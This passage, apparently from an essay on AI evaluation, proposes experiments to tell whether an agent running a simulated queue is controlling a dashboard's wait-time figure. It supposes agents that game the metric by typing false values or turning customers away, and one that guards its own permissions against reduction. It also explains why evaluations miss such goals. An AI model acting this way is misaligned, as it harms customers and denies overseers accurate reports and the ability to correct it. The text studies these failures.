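The agent may have other ways to reach the same result. It could turn customers away, move them to another queue or, if the simulation allows it, type a five into the dashboard. Fixing the number of clerks would block its usual method and show whether it finds another. If the agent typed in the number while customers waited 20 minutes, that would be strong evidence that it was controlling the dashboard figure. An agent that left the dashboard alone might still be controlling the figure but have a separate rule against tampering.

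Finally, the experimenter can change the instruction from five minutes to eight and see whether the figure moves to match. Deleting the instruction partway through would show whether the agent still needs it or has begun to copy its own earlier actions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes interventions to distinguish an apparent goal from a mechanism that stores goal information. Cipresso adds that any such model of behavior must predict responses to new disturbances, not just fit responses to old ones. An experimenter who concludes that the agent controls the figure should therefore predict its response to a new pattern of dashboard errors before running that test.

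### Goals that the queue would not show

The experiment could show a difference between what someone asked for and what the agent maintains, before that difference harms customers in a real queue. On ordinary days the dashboard is accurate, the actual and displayed waits both stay near five minutes, and nobody would notice the difference.

But the test would not reveal a goal that the simulated queue gives the agent no occasion to pursue. Suppose the agent also protects its own permissions whenever somebody proposes to reduce them. If nobody proposes this in the simulation, the agent will behave like one without this goal, no matter how many times the experimenter runs it. To detect the goal, the experimenter would have to suspect it and write such a proposal into the simulation. The drift experiments with traders had the same limitation, since a model with strong views on a third kind of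 investment had no way to show them.

Rare behavior is hard to find even in the right situation. If an agent edits the dashboard in one run out of 1,000, there is a 74 percent chance that 300 runs will contain no example. It would take about 3,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. An experimenter who knew what triggers the behavior could create that condition each time and might need only a few runs.
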